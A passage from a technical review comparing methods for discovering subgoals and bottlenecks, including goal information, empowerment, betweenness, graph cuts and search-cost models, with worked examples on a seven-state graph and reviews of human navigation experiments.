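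Suppose an agent at D has four equally likely options, each ending at a different outer state after two moves. The final state carries 2 bits of information about the option. The agent uses 1 bit at D to choose a side and 1 bit at a3 or b3 to choose between the two outer states there, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. If the agent starts at a1 and its two options lead to b1 and b2, it uses its only bit at b3 and none at D. New goal information gave the same result for trips that cross the doorway.

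Modhe and colleagues tested the method as an exploration bonus in the same way as Goyal and colleagues, on some of the same mazes. Since InfoBot's code wasn't public, they wrote their own version. They also ran all the methods for about ten times as many steps, which had a large effect on the results.

| Source of the exploration bonus | Five small rooms, Goyal and colleagues | Five small rooms, Modhe and colleagues | Six rooms, some of them large, Modhe and colleagues |
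|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts alone | 0% | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| Visit counts, with a higher bonus at corners and doorways | – | – | 85.9% |
| Untrained random encoder | – | 98.8% | 79.5% |
| InfoBot | 85% | 79.1% | 90.9% |
| IR-VIC | – | 99.4% | 92.9% |

In the five-room maze, a visit-count bonus took the agent from complete failure to almost complete success. Even a random encoder did better than InfoBot. So the InfoBot paper's most impressive result may be about how quickly an agent learns, and it doesn't show that agents need decision states to solve the maze. The rooms are also too small to test subgoals well, because in them a bonus for corners and doorways is equivalent to an ordinary visit-count bonus.

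The six-room maze is a better test. IR-VIC beat InfoBot by 2 percentage points, but each figure has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the two are about level. That is still a good result for IR-VIC, which found its subgoals without using any goals. Both beat visit counts by 4 to 6 points, while a hand-placed bonus for corners and doorways did no better than visit counts. This is some evidence that a trained information score picks up more than a list of landmarks would, though a bonus based on betweenness or on a cut would have been a more informative comparison.

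While learning its options, IR-VIC also had the help of the agent's exact coordinates, which went to the part of the network that identifies the option from the final state. Modhe and colleagues chose $\beta$ by measuring success at reaching goals in a separate set of mazes, so the method was not entirely free of goals. The choice of $\beta$ matters because, in their simpler test worlds, a value of 1 led to poorer options and in some cases to none at all, and the option information then fell to zero everywhere.

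### Goal revelation

IR-VIC's inequality connects empowerment with information about an agent's options, which aren't goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) connect empowerment with information about goals in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a preprint dated November 2026. They want to measure how much power a person keeps when an AI assistant controls part of the environment. They don't look for subgoals, but their central quantity, goal revelation, is closely related to van Dijk's. Goal revelation is $I(G;\xi \mid s)$, the amount that an observer learns about the person's goal $G$ from the whole trajectory $\xi$ that starts in state $s$. If different moves always lead to different states, it equals the sum of new goal information over the trajectory.

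They place it in a chain of inequalities:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The lower bound $B(s)$ rises with the person's ability to achieve each possible goal. If the person reliably achieves their goal, and no outcome satisfies two goals, an observer can guess the goal from the outcome. The third quantity measures how much the person's actual behaviour influences the trajectory. The last quantity is a version of empowerment that covers whole trajectories and lets each action depend on what has happened so far.

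Suppose that a person on the seven-state graph has four steps to reach a goal state, that all seven states are equally likely to be the goal, and that staying put is allowed. Every goal can be reached from every starting state, so the trajectory always gives the full 2.81 bits of information about the goal. But there are 147 different four-step trajectories from a3, 125 from D and 110 from an outer state, which gives empowerments of 7.20, 6.97 and 6.78 bits. By this measure a3 is the best state to be in, although it has no advantage in reaching the goals. The empowerment above 2.81 bits comes from different routes to the same final state, which the goals in this example don't distinguish.

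Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, an assistant can either let the person operate seven switches unrelated to any goal or give the person access to four goals. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and access to the goals provides 3.70, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, even though they reveal nothing about the goal and access to the goals reveals it completely.

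High revelation doesn't guarantee success either. If someone swapped the controls so that pursuing b1 led to b2 and pursuing b2 led to b1, an observer who knew about the swap would learn as much as before, but the person would never get what they wanted. Swapping the labels does no harm in IR-VIC, because the agent assigns them itself. In InfoBot, the reward term rules out such a swap, because an agent that reaches the wrong goal gets no reward.

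Across 50,000 states from 1,000 randomly generated one-step problems, empowerment and goal revelation tended to rise and fall together. But the same state scored highest on both measures in only 57.8 per cent of the problems, even though every outcome was a possible goal and no labels had been swapped. We therefore can't substitute one measure for the other to find the single best state.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe other work since 2019 that has weakened the general case for discovering skills by mutual information. In 2022 Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine proved that such methods don't learn skills that are optimal for every possible reward, although the skills can be a good starting point for adapting to an unknown one. METRA, a 2024 method, does not use the mutual-information objective because it didn't lead to a useful spread of behaviour. IR-VIC finds its subgoals with a mutual-information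 objective, although neither result is about decision states.

### Free energy and averaging over neighbouring cells

A more recent method looks for bottlenecks by asking where experience from nearby states stops being helpful. Early in training, an agent in an open room can learn faster if it pools what it knows about neighbouring cells, since most of them call for the same move. Pooling goes wrong at a doorway, where the cells on either side of the opening may call for different moves. In December 2024 Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations*, turned this into an algorithm:

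1. The agent learns the value of each action in each cell as it tries to reach a goal. It also keeps a pooled value for each action, averaged over the 3 × 3 block around the cell.
2. For both sets of values it estimates $\pi_{TS}(a \mid s,m)$, the probability that action $a$ is the best one in state $s$ according to the set of values $m$.
3. It calculates a free energy for each set and prefers the set with the lower one.
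4. Whenever the preferred set changes between one cell and the next, it adds 1 to the count of the cell it has just entered.
5. Cells with counts above an automatically chosen threshold, and higher than those of their neighbours, become subgoals.

Free energy here combines uncertainty about the best action with a penalty for departing from the agent's usual behaviour $\pi_B$. For the unpooled values, its minimum is

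$$F(s) = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \sum_a \pi_B(a \mid s)\; \pi_{TS}(a \mid s)^{\alpha},$$

and the pooled version adds a correction that keeps it close to the unpooled one. (This follows from their closed-form solution. One term in the printed definition of free energy doesn't match it.) With four actions, uniform usual behaviour and their setting of $\alpha = 4$, the free energy is 0.35 if one action is certainly the best and 1.39 if all four are equally likely to be. The agent therefore prefers whichever set of values gives it a clearer idea of what to do.

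This method compares what an agent would do in neighbouring states for the same goal, whereas van Dijk's method and InfoBot compare what it would do in one state for different goals. Like van Dijk's compass-like groups of goals, this method depends on actions having the same names in every cell. The moves in the seven-state example have no such names, so we can't compute this criterion for it.

Mesbah and colleagues tried the method on grids with two, three, four and nine rooms, on rooms with a teleporter and on a room with a hallway. In the two-room grid, it found the doorway by the fortieth episode, but by the fiftieth it had also marked cells along the best route to the goal. It also marked cells around the teleporter and some of the doorways in the nine-room grid. In a two-room world with continuous positions, the changes of preference concentrated near the doorway too. They note that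 the start and the goal have to be in different rooms for the method to identify the bottlenecks. The result therefore depends on the task, and an agent whose goal was always in its own room might never identify the doorway.

They say that the method finds bottlenecks faster than graph methods and handles noise better, but they ran no graph method for comparison. They compared it with counting how often the agent visits each cell, and judged the results by looking at maps. Their method looked better on grids where a third of the actions failed.

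The method tolerated noise in the tests, still marking sensible cells in grids of two, three and four rooms when half of the actions failed. But this kind of noise may not affect a graph method either. A failed action moves the agent to a randomly chosen neighbouring cell, and if the agent could have stepped into that cell anyway, the failure adds no edge to the state graph. Betweenness with equal edge weights would then be the same with 50 per cent failures as with none. Noise that occasionally moved the agent through a wall would be a much harder test, because each such move would add a false shortcut to the graph.

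Mesbah and colleagues leave it to future work to build options from these subgoals, so there is no evidence yet on whether the subgoals help an agent learn.

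## Subgoals that make planning cheaper, and what people choose

A third view is that a good subgoal reduces the time an agent needs to find plans and the memory it needs to store them, averaged over the tasks it is likely to face. If that is right, betweenness, cuts and goal information are proxies, useful only insofar as they pick out the states that reduce this time and memory.

### Writing optimal behaviour down compactly

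A bad set of subgoals can be worse than none. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated agents learning a route through a grid of rooms. Compared with an agent that had no ready-made routines, one with routines for reaching the doorways learned much faster, and one with routines for reaching corners learned much more slowly. They then looked for a score to identify the best hierarchy for a whole set of tasks.

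Each candidate hierarchy is a division of the state graph into connected regions. In each region, the agent has one option for every state just outside that it can step into. The agent needs a top-level policy for every task, which picks a move or an option, and one policy for every option, which all the tasks share. Suppose we fill in all these policies at random. The score of the hierarchy is the probability that the agent then behaves optimally on every task:

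$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{hierarchy}) = \prod_i k_i^{-r_i}\, d_i^{-o_i}.$$

The product runs over every move on the shortest paths for all the tasks. For move $i$, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of the agent's current state, and $k_i$ is that number plus the number of options the agent can start there. The exponent $r_i$ is 1 if the move settles a new entry in a top-level policy, $o_i$ is 1 if it settles a new entry in an option's policy, and each is 0 otherwise. A move inside an option therefore doesn't change the product if an earlier task has already settled it.

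The negative logarithm of this probability is the number of bits needed to describe the behaviour, so the hierarchy with the highest score gives the shortest description. Solway and colleagues prove that this hierarchy also minimises the geometric mean of the number of random attempts an agent needs to find the right policy for a task or subtask.

Options shorten the top-level policies, but they also add choices at every state where they can start. In the seven-state example, the extra choices add more bits than the options save. The 42 shortest paths take 118 bits to describe if the graph is one region, and 126 if we divide it between D and b3. Options shorten the total description in larger graphs. In a grid of four rooms, the best hierarchy separates the rooms at the doorways, and in the Towers of Hanoi it has three regions, one for each position of the largest disc.

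This score and relevant goal information are both in bits, but Solway and colleagues count how much information the agent has to store to behave optimally on all its tasks, while Van Dijk counts how much information about its current goal the agent has to use to choose one action.

The two measures once picked out the same kind of state, by accident. Many routes through a room are equally short, and Solway and colleagues had to choose one for each pair of states. With some choices, the best hierarchy also set apart a single state near the centre of a room. They recognised that van Dijk and Polani had found peaks in goal information at such states, but they attributed their own result to routes that happened to concentrate on a few edges. To avoid this "nuisance effect", they sampled 100,000 sets of shortest paths and used the set whose traffic best matched the average over all shortest paths.

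That was reasonable because their purpose was to predict averages across people. But van Dijk's information-saving agent funnels its own routes in the same way, so a crossing in the middle of a room might belong in the optimal hierarchy for such an agent.

### Four experiments with virtual towns and a puzzle

Solway and colleagues tested whether people find these hierarchies without instruction. In the first experiment, 40 participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations, each with exactly three neighbours, by drilling which locations were next to each other. They never saw a map. Before making any deliveries, they chose a place for a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere. After adjustment for chance, they made one of the two bottleneck locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations.

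A bus stop isn't quite a subgoal, though. The best place for one is close to everywhere else, whether or not that place makes planning easier, and the bottleneck in this town was central.

The next two experiments, which did not involve a bus stop, used a town of 19 locations with a single bottleneck. Participants saw its map from time to time. Ten people had to click either all the locations along a shortest route, in any order, or just one of them. They strongly tended to click the bottleneck first. Another 21 people had to say whether a trip between two locations would take them through a third. They gave correct answers faster when the third location was the bottleneck, even when the right answer was no. This suggests that they had worked out whether to cross the bottleneck before filling in the rest of the route.

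In the last experiment, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles, some of which had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions of the optimal hierarchy and the other crossing two. Seventeen people chose the single-boundary solution more often, and seven chose the other. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* cites the same kind of preference as evidence that people plan hierarchically.

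These experiments are good evidence that people plan around bottlenecks, but they give only weak support for this particular score, because almost every method in the field would choose the same bottlenecks.

### Making the search less random

The score also has an awkward requirement, since computing it takes all the shortest paths, and an agent that already has those doesn't need to plan. McNamee, Wolpert and Lengyel (2016), in *Efficient state-space modularization for planning*, therefore measure the cost of the search itself. They assume the worst case, an agent that plans by trying moves at random. The planning description length of a trip from $s$ to $g$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the path that this random search takes:

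$$L(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(\text{path})\right] = \sum_{v \ne g} N_g(s,v)\, H_v.$$

Here $N_g(s,v)$ is the expected number of visits to state $v$ before the search reaches $g$, and $H_v$ is the entropy of the next move from $v$. A long corridor in which the agent can only go forward adds no bits, because there is no choice to specify. In the seven-state example, each visit to a3 or b3 adds 1.58 bits and each visit to any other state adds 1 bit, for an average total of 18.0 bits per trip.

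McNamee and colleagues divide the states into modules. The agent first searches for a sequence of modules and then searches inside each one for a path to the next. The best division minimises the total description length of the search across modules and the searches within them. McNamee and colleagues apply this method to a 55-state street network of London's Soho.

Adding up a state's contribution $N_g(s,v)H_v$ over all trips gives what they call its entropic centrality. They report that it correlates strongly with the number of neighbours in Soho. When all starts and goals are equally likely and every move is reversible, the relationship is in fact exact. The expected number of visits is

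$$N_g(s,v) = \frac{d_v}{2}\left(\rho_{sg} + \rho_{vg} - \rho_{sv}\right),$$

where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ and $\rho$ is the commute time between two states divided by twice the number of edges. When we sum over all starts and goals, the last two terms cancel, so total visits are proportional to $d_v$ and entropic centrality is proportional to $d_v \log d_v$. In the seven-state example it is 4.4 bits per trip for a3 and b3 and 1.8 bits for D, the same as for an outer state. Entropic centrality on its own therefore can't detect a doorway.

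To find bottlenecks, McNamee and colleagues measure, for each trip, how sharply a state's contribution differs from those of its neighbours, and then average over trips. This works on the graphs that Solway and colleagues used. In the ten-location town, the two bottleneck locations score highest, and the next highest seem to be those that participants chose next most often. In the 19-location town, the bottleneck scores highest, followed by the well-connected centres of the two halves. In the seven-state example, a3 and b3 score higher (3.6 bits) than D (3.1), but this order reverses if we weight each difference by the probability of moving to the neighbour instead of from it.

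The resulting modules can differ from the hierarchies of Solway and colleagues. In an open space with no walls, McNamee and colleagues' method still divides the states into modules, because a small area is easier to search than a large one, while Solway and colleagues' method finds no useful hierarchy. When a corridor connects two rooms, McNamee and colleagues' method makes the corridor a separate module, while Solway and colleagues' method attaches it to one of the rooms. McNamee and colleagues report that their division of the two-room graph gives descriptions that are shorter by an average of 182 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but Solway and colleagues' division is better by their own score. Each method does better on the measure it was built to optimise, so we can't tell from this comparison which modules an agent should want.

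The comparisons with people and animals all use data that other researchers had already published:

- Students in Toronto imagined walking routes across their campus. Mental travel was faster than real walking, and more so for long routes, with the advantage levelling off as routes grew longer. The model gave a curve of the same shape, but on the map of Soho.
- In people navigating a virtual Soho, activity in the hippocampus followed changes in the number of connecting streets more closely than changes in betweenness or closeness. In simulated trips, changes in the number of streets had a correlation of 0.79 with changes in planning cost.
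- After rats had learned a T-shaped maze, neurons in the striatum fired at the start, around the junction and at the goal. The model makes the junction a module of its own.
- In rodents trained to press a lever eight times, more neurons marked the start of the sequence than the end. The model needs longer codes for starting the sequence than for stopping it.

None of these tests is very demanding, though it is appealing that one quantity fits such different findings. The brain-scan result is the most relevant here because it appears to count against betweenness. However, McNamee and colleagues didn't test planning cost against the scans directly, and a measure that depends so heavily on the number of neighbours was bound to follow changes in that number. The scans also recorded activity during travel, which may reflect how many choices a person faces at a junction rather than which places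 they use as subgoals.

### Charging for search time

The most general version of the cost view comes from Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. They let the planner use any search algorithm and charge it for both the length of the route and the running time of the search. For a single stretch from state $s$ to subgoal $z$, the value is

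$$R(s,z) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\pi| + t\,\bigr],$$

where $|\pi|$ is the length of the route that the algorithm returns, $t$ is the running time, and the average is over the algorithm's random choices. The planner then puts stretches together in the best possible way. With a set of subgoals $Z$ and a final goal $g$,

$$V_Z^g(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \left\{ R(s,z) + V_Z^g(z) \right\}, \qquad V_Z^g(g) = 0.$$

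Since $g$ is among the choices, the planner can always ignore its subgoals and search for the goal directly. It can also accept a longer route if that route is easier to find, like someone who walks to the post office by way of a familiar café. The value of the whole set is an average over tasks,

$$V(Z) = \sum_{s,g} p(s,g)\, V_Z^g(s),$$

and the best subgoals are the ones that maximise it. The result depends on the graph, the task distribution and the search algorithm. It also depends on an exchange rate, because one step of search counts the same as one step of travel. Correa and colleagues fix that rate and don't estimate it from behaviour.

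They describe four algorithms. A random walk moves to random neighbours until it reaches the goal. Depth-first search follows one route without revisiting states and backs up at dead ends. Breadth-first search examines all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on, which requires remembering every state it has seen. Iterative-deepening search runs depth-first search with a limit of one step, then two, then three, until it finds the goal. It examines the same states repeatedly but only has to remember its current route. Classic studies of how chess players think describe a similar strategy.

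The table below gives the average work per trip in the seven-state example when one subgoal is available. For iterative deepening and breadth-first search, work is the route length plus the number of states the search enters, including the start. For the random walk, it is the number of steps.

| Available subgoal | Iterative deepening | Breadth-first search | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
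| D | 9.9 | 6.7 | 19.8 |
| a3 or b3 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 22.1 |
| An outer state | 13.0 | 6.7 | 28.2 |

Subgoals help iterative deepening most because the number of states it enters rises steeply with distance. A search from a1 to b1 enters 25 states on average, while searching from a1 to D and then from D to b1 enters 7.5 and 8, or 15.5 in total. Breadth-first search never examines a state twice, so a subgoal does not shorten the search on such a small graph. A subgoal makes the random walk slower, because the walk might have reached the goal without passing through the subgoal. Correa and colleagues have to force the walk to use a subgoal to rank the states.

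Iterative deepening ranks the states in the same order as betweenness: D, then a3 and b3, then the outer states. But the two criteria can disagree even on this graph. When b1 is the only goal, weighted betweenness ranks b3 above D, but iterative deepening still takes less search effort with D, an average of 11.8 compared with 12.3 for b3, because D divides the long trips more evenly. Betweenness counts how many trips a state lies on, but the saving also depends on where the state falls along each trip.

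### Comparing the criteria on 11,117 graphs

Correa and colleagues compared the criteria on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight states and two-way edges. Earlier researchers had usually used a few hand-picked graphs, most with an obvious bottleneck. On each graph, Correa and colleagues scored every state under each model, with all pairs of start and goal equally likely. They calculated the correlation between each pair of models and averaged it over the graphs.

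Besides their own models, they tested betweenness, the number of neighbours, the score of Solway and colleagues, and two other methods. One, which they call QCut, favours states whose value in the second eigenvector is closest to zero, so it is closer to L-Cut than to the original Q-Cut. The other is a 2020 model by Tomov and colleagues, in which people infer hidden regions from how densely states are connected.

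The computation needed to plan with iterative deepening correlated strongly with betweenness, although Correa and colleagues know of no proof that connects them. The computation needed with a random walk correlated strongly with the number of neighbours, and both amounts of computation correlated moderately with QCut. The computation needed with breadth-first search, Solway and colleagues' model, and Tomov and colleagues' model did not correlate closely with each other or with any of the other measures. So whether a graph measure is a good proxy for the computation needed to plan depends on how the agent searches.

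Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of the same paper, did prove a connection between the random walk and QCut. If the agent has to pass through subgoal $z$, its average cost is the average commute time between $z$ and all states. When every state has the same number of neighbours, the value of $z$ is

$$V(\{z\}) = -n \sum_{k \ge 2} \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\left(e_k(z)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

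where $e_k$ and $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. The second eigenvector has the highest weight. If we keep only that term, the best subgoal is the state whose value $e_2(z)$ is closest to zero, which is QCut's rule. In the seven-state example that state is D.

The same eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is low when a narrow link holds the graph together and high when connections are dense throughout, leaving no clear regions. When $\lambda_2$ was high, the random-walk cost followed the number of neighbours very closely. When it was low, the correlation was weaker and varied more from graph to graph, because a well-connected state may be less useful than a bottleneck. In the seven-state example, a3 has more neighbours than D but is a worse subgoal for a random walk.

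Iterative deepening and betweenness also agreed in an example without obvious regions. Both gave the highest ranks to states close to many others, which are hubs rather than doorways between regions. Their top two states were at most two steps from every other state. The model of Tomov and colleagues, which looks for regions, spread its predictions over many states. The account based on planning effort therefore also applies when there are no obvious regions to separate.

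### What 806 people chose

To test the models on people, Correa and colleagues randomly chose 30 of the 1,676 graphs that had enough long trips for the experiment. Each participant learned one graph. The states appeared as icons in random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the graph. While moving, participants saw only the connections of their current state, but they could look at all the connections after every four trials. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated well enough to be included, with 21 to 30 per graph.

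Pilot tests had shown a problem. The states that the cost model and betweenness favoured were also the ones people visited most, so participants could simply have named familiar places. Correa and colleagues therefore alternated 30 longer trips with 30 one-step trips, chosen to even out the number of visits. They then asked three kinds of question:

- For ten pairs of locations, participants planned the trip and named a place they would pass "along the way".
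- For the same ten pairs, they named the location they would "set as a subgoal", or clicked on the goal if they had none.
- Once, at the end, they picked a location that they would like to be able to teleport to.

People's answers were somewhat related to the routes they had taken. Those who named subgoals more often tended to have taken shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29 with route length). When several shortest routes existed, 75.4 per cent of people's routes were consistent with the subgoal they later named, compared with 70.5 per cent of routes chosen at random. This difference is reliable but small. Correa and colleagues note that minutes passed between the trips and the questions, which probably weakened the link.

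The table shows how much better each model predicted the answers than random choice did. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, so higher is better, and they are comparable only within a column.

| Model | "Set as a subgoal" | "Along the way" | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Cost with iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Cost with breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
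| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the person visited the state | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| QCut | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Cost with a random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Betweenness fitted best on all three questions, followed each time by the iterative-deepening cost. Correa and colleagues found that these two models also best predicted which of several equally short routes people would take. QCut did badly, and its coefficient was negative for the two questions about trips, so people tended to avoid the states it scores highly.

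Correa and colleagues suggest that people use betweenness as a shortcut to find subgoals that reduce search. This is plausible because a state's betweenness is highly correlated with how much it reduces search as a subgoal, and because finding the best subgoals by brute force would take longer than solving the task. But the results fit equally well with people favoring states that lie between others for reasons unrelated to search. Their only preregistered comparison was between the model based on iterative-deepening search and the model of Solway and colleagues. The search model did better, but the Solway model could only mark each state as a boundary or not, which put it at a disadvantage against models that grade every state.

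It is also unclear how people would estimate betweenness, since calculating it requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of states. The one-step trips were meant to rule out an easy method, counting visits to each state. They do rule out counting every visit, but someone who remembered only the longer trips, which took some planning, could still get a fair estimate.

The questions may also favour betweenness. Each model gives a state one score for the whole graph, whichever trip the question is about. If a participant has no subgoals and names any state on a shortest route from A to B, then over many trips they will name each state roughly in proportion to how many routes it lies on, which is what betweenness measures. The "along the way" question invites such answers, and its pattern of answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the pattern for the explicit subgoal question. The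 teleportation question avoids this problem, and betweenness led by a wide margin there too. But people agreed least about that question, and like the bus stop question, it favours states close to all the others. Closeness centrality wasn't among the models.

More recently, *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks develop human-like subgoal preferences when they learn to traverse graphs. Learning routes may therefore be enough to produce these preferences, without any explicit weighing of how much computation a search takes.

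### Goal information has not had the same test

None of the models in the table measures goal information. The closest, by Solway and colleagues, uses bits to describe stored behaviour rather than the current goal. The study therefore gives no reason to rank betweenness above van Dijk's account as an explanation of what people choose.

The comparison would be easy to add. With a rule for choosing among equally short routes, new goal information can be computed for all 30 graphs from the same assumption of equally likely trips, and the existing answers could be scored against it. The seven-state example suggests that the two accounts would differ, because new goal information is highest at a3 and b3, while betweenness and the iterative-deepening cost are highest at D.

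Even then, the experiment would be limited because everyone practised on trips drawn evenly from the longer ones, so nobody learned that some goals were much more common than others. Giving two groups the same graph but different common goals would test more directly whether people's subgoals depend on what they need to know.

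## Why the two kinds of criterion often agree

Although betweenness and goal information rank the seven states differently, van Dijk found that on maps of rooms his transition points tend to coincide with the subgoals found from the state graph. He expects an agent to need new goal information where its choice no longer depends on its past, which is especially likely at states that join well-connected regions. This explanation fits b3, because an agent that arrives there from D and continues has to choose between b1 and b2 wherever it started. It doesn't fit D, where an agent passing through always leaves by the side it didn't come from. Three mathematical results explain the agreement more exactly, each under its own conditions.

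### Traffic times branching

We can derive the first result by counting moves. Suppose that moves are deterministic and reversible, that there is exactly one shortest path between any two of the $n$ states, and that all ordered pairs of start and goal are equally likely. The agent follows the shortest path and stops at its goal. It then makes a move from state $v$ on the $n-1$ trips that start there and on the $2B(v)$ trips that pass through, where $B(v)$ is the betweenness of $v$ with each pair of states counted once. A trip from $s$ to $t$ takes $d(s,t)$ moves, so the share of all moves that the agent makes from $v$ is

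$$T(v) = \frac{2B(v) + n - 1}{\sum_{s \ne t} d(s,t)}.$$

The state and the goal together determine the next move, so the one-step goal information at $v$ is the entropy of the moves from $v$, and

$$I(G;A \mid S) = \sum_v T(v)\, H(A \mid S = v).$$

Each state therefore contributes its traffic multiplied by its branching, which is how evenly that traffic divides among the exits. In the seven-state example, the distances add up to 92.

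| State | Betweenness | Share of moves | Entropy of exits (bits) | Contribution (bits per move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a3, b3 | 8 | 22/92 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| D | 9 | 24/92 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 0 | 6/92 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

Across the seven states, the contribution has a correlation of 0.96 with betweenness, yet the two measures disagree about which state comes first.

We should expect this pattern in general, because traffic can vary far more between states than branching can. With two rooms of 100 states each and a doorway between them, the agent makes 20,200 moves from the doorway and 200 from a state that no shortest path crosses. Branching is at most $\log_2 k$ bits at a state with $k$ neighbours, which is 2 bits for a grid cell with four.

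At a busy state, branching can't be very low either. The path from $t$ to $s$ is the path from $s$ to $t$ in reverse, so the agent crosses each edge equally often in both directions. Of the pairs whose path uses a particular edge at $v$, at most $B(v)$ continue through another edge of $v$ and at most $n-1$ have $v$ as an endpoint. No exit can therefore take more than

$$\frac{B(v) + n - 1}{2B(v) + n - 1}$$

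of the moves from $v$. If $B(v)$ is much larger than $n$, this is barely more than half, and the entropy can't be much below 1 bit.

So a busy state with four neighbours contributes goal information equal to between about one and two times its share of the moves. If it has more than about twice the traffic of another such state, it also contributes more goal information. A smaller difference in traffic doesn't guarantee this. For example, D has only 9 per cent more traffic than a3, and a3's third exit makes up for the difference. The derivation explains why the same states stand out on both measures, which is the weakest of the three senses of agreement, but it doesn't show that both measures rank them in the same order.

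Physicists studying how hard it is to navigate a network arrived at nearly the same product. *Searchability of networks*, by Rosvall, Grönlund and colleagues, adds up traffic times $\log_2 k$ over all nodes, where $k$ is the number of links at a node. The sum is the number of bits a traveller needs to find the right exits if all exits seem equally likely beforehand. In the seven-state example it is 118 bits for the 42 trips, or 2.80 per trip. Solway and colleagues' score gave the same 118 bits for the undivided graph, since it also counts $\log_2 k$ for every move. Goal information is lower, at 2.46 bits per trip, because some exits are more common than others and the agent can use that.

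In *Hide and seek on complex networks*, Sneppen, Trusina and Rosvall use "road entropy" to measure how predictable the traffic around a node is, which is close to measuring the branching factor on its own.

### New goal information is harder to link to betweenness

The derivation covers one-step goal information, but van Dijk's subgoals depend on new goal information, which excludes whatever the agent's past already reflects. The two quantities differ greatly at a doorway that has two neighbours and is the only link between two equally large regions. As the regions grow, the doorway's one-step goal information approaches half a bit per trip. Its new goal information comes only from trips that start there, as at D, so it is $1/n$ bits per trip. As the world gets larger, the doorway's betweenness therefore rises while its new goal information falls towards zero.

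The new information must appear elsewhere, most likely just past the doorway, where the agent starts to choose among destinations in the next room. In an open grid, betweenness also peaks in the cells that flank a doorway. The two kinds of criterion may therefore agree better on maps of rooms than on the seven-state graph.

Some of the agreement also comes about because van Dijk weights new goal information by visits, which are closely related to betweenness for an agent that takes shortest paths. This weighting would rank corners, which stood out on the 2010 map by van Dijk and colleagues, lower because few paths pass through them.

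The two measures in *Information Horizons in Networks*, by Trusina, Rosvall and Sneppen, come closer to new information. In the basic measure, a traveller knows which link they arrived by and can rule it out. In the weighted version, the traveller also knows how much traffic each remaining exit carries and expects to take each one in proportion to its traffic. On the seven-state graph, the basic measure averages 1.93 bits per trip, the weighted one 1.46 and new goal information 1.25. The weighted measure is higher than new goal information because local traffic doesn't capture the agent's whole past. An agent that reaches a3 from a1 is certain to continue to D, but the traffic figures still leave some chance of a2.

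In the real networks that Trusina and colleagues studied, including the streets of Malmö, knowing the traffic made distant targets easier to find but targets within about three links harder, because a traveller who follows the flow overlooks small side roads. A nearby target is also harder to reach in the seven-state example, where the single step from a1 to a2 takes 2.58 bits under the weighted measure and 1 bit under the basic measure. Goal information averages over easy and hard goals like these, and a state's total traffic doesn't separate them.

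### When shortest paths tie, moves fail or the agent wanders

Ties affect both factors. If several moves are equally good for a goal, the state and goal no longer determine the action, and we have to subtract the leftover randomness:

$$I(G;A \mid S=s) = H(A \mid S=s) - H(A \mid S=s,\, G).$$

The lower bound of about 1 bit then no longer holds. Traffic also depends on how the agent breaks ties. Ordinary betweenness counts all shortest paths between two states equally, but van Dijk's information-saving agent concentrates its traffic on preferred routes.

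Rosvall and colleagues found that the tie rule hardly matters in the networks they tested. Choosing equally among the best exits at each node required at most a few per cent more information than the minimum possible. This is weaker evidence about grids, which have far more ties. For example, an open room of 10 × 10 cells has 48,620 shortest paths between opposite corners.

This problem affects doorways less. An agent in a one-cell doorway has only one sensible move for any given goal, so the doorway keeps its full bit of one-step information, while cells on the open floor lose some of theirs. Ties could therefore make doorways stand out more in a world of rooms.

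Noise can change traffic without changing betweenness. Suppose the door at D sticks, so that half of all attempts to leave D fail and the agent stays there. On average, the agent now makes 48 decisions at D, out of 116 in total. D's contribution rises to 0.41 bits per decision and a3's falls to 0.27, which reverses their order even though the shortest paths haven't changed. New goal information doesn't change in this way, because a repeated attempt reveals nothing more about the goal.

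An agent that doesn't take shortest paths will visit states that betweenness doesn't count. *Networks and Our Limited Information Horizon* describes a traveller who needs 13 bits to follow the shortest path. If the traveller can use at most 1 bit at each node, the trip is three steps longer but takes only 8 bits in total. In the extreme case, an agent that ignores its goal uses no goal information at any state, but it still passes through some states more often than others.

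### Cuts as a rate of forgetting

The second result concerns regions. In *An information-theoretic derivation of min-cut based clustering*, Raj and Wiggins (2008) set out to explain why two formulas for cutting graphs work so well. One is the normalized cut, which L-Cut uses and which measures a region by its number of edges. The other is the average cut, which uses the number of states instead. Researchers had adopted both because they gave good results, without deriving them from a more general principle.

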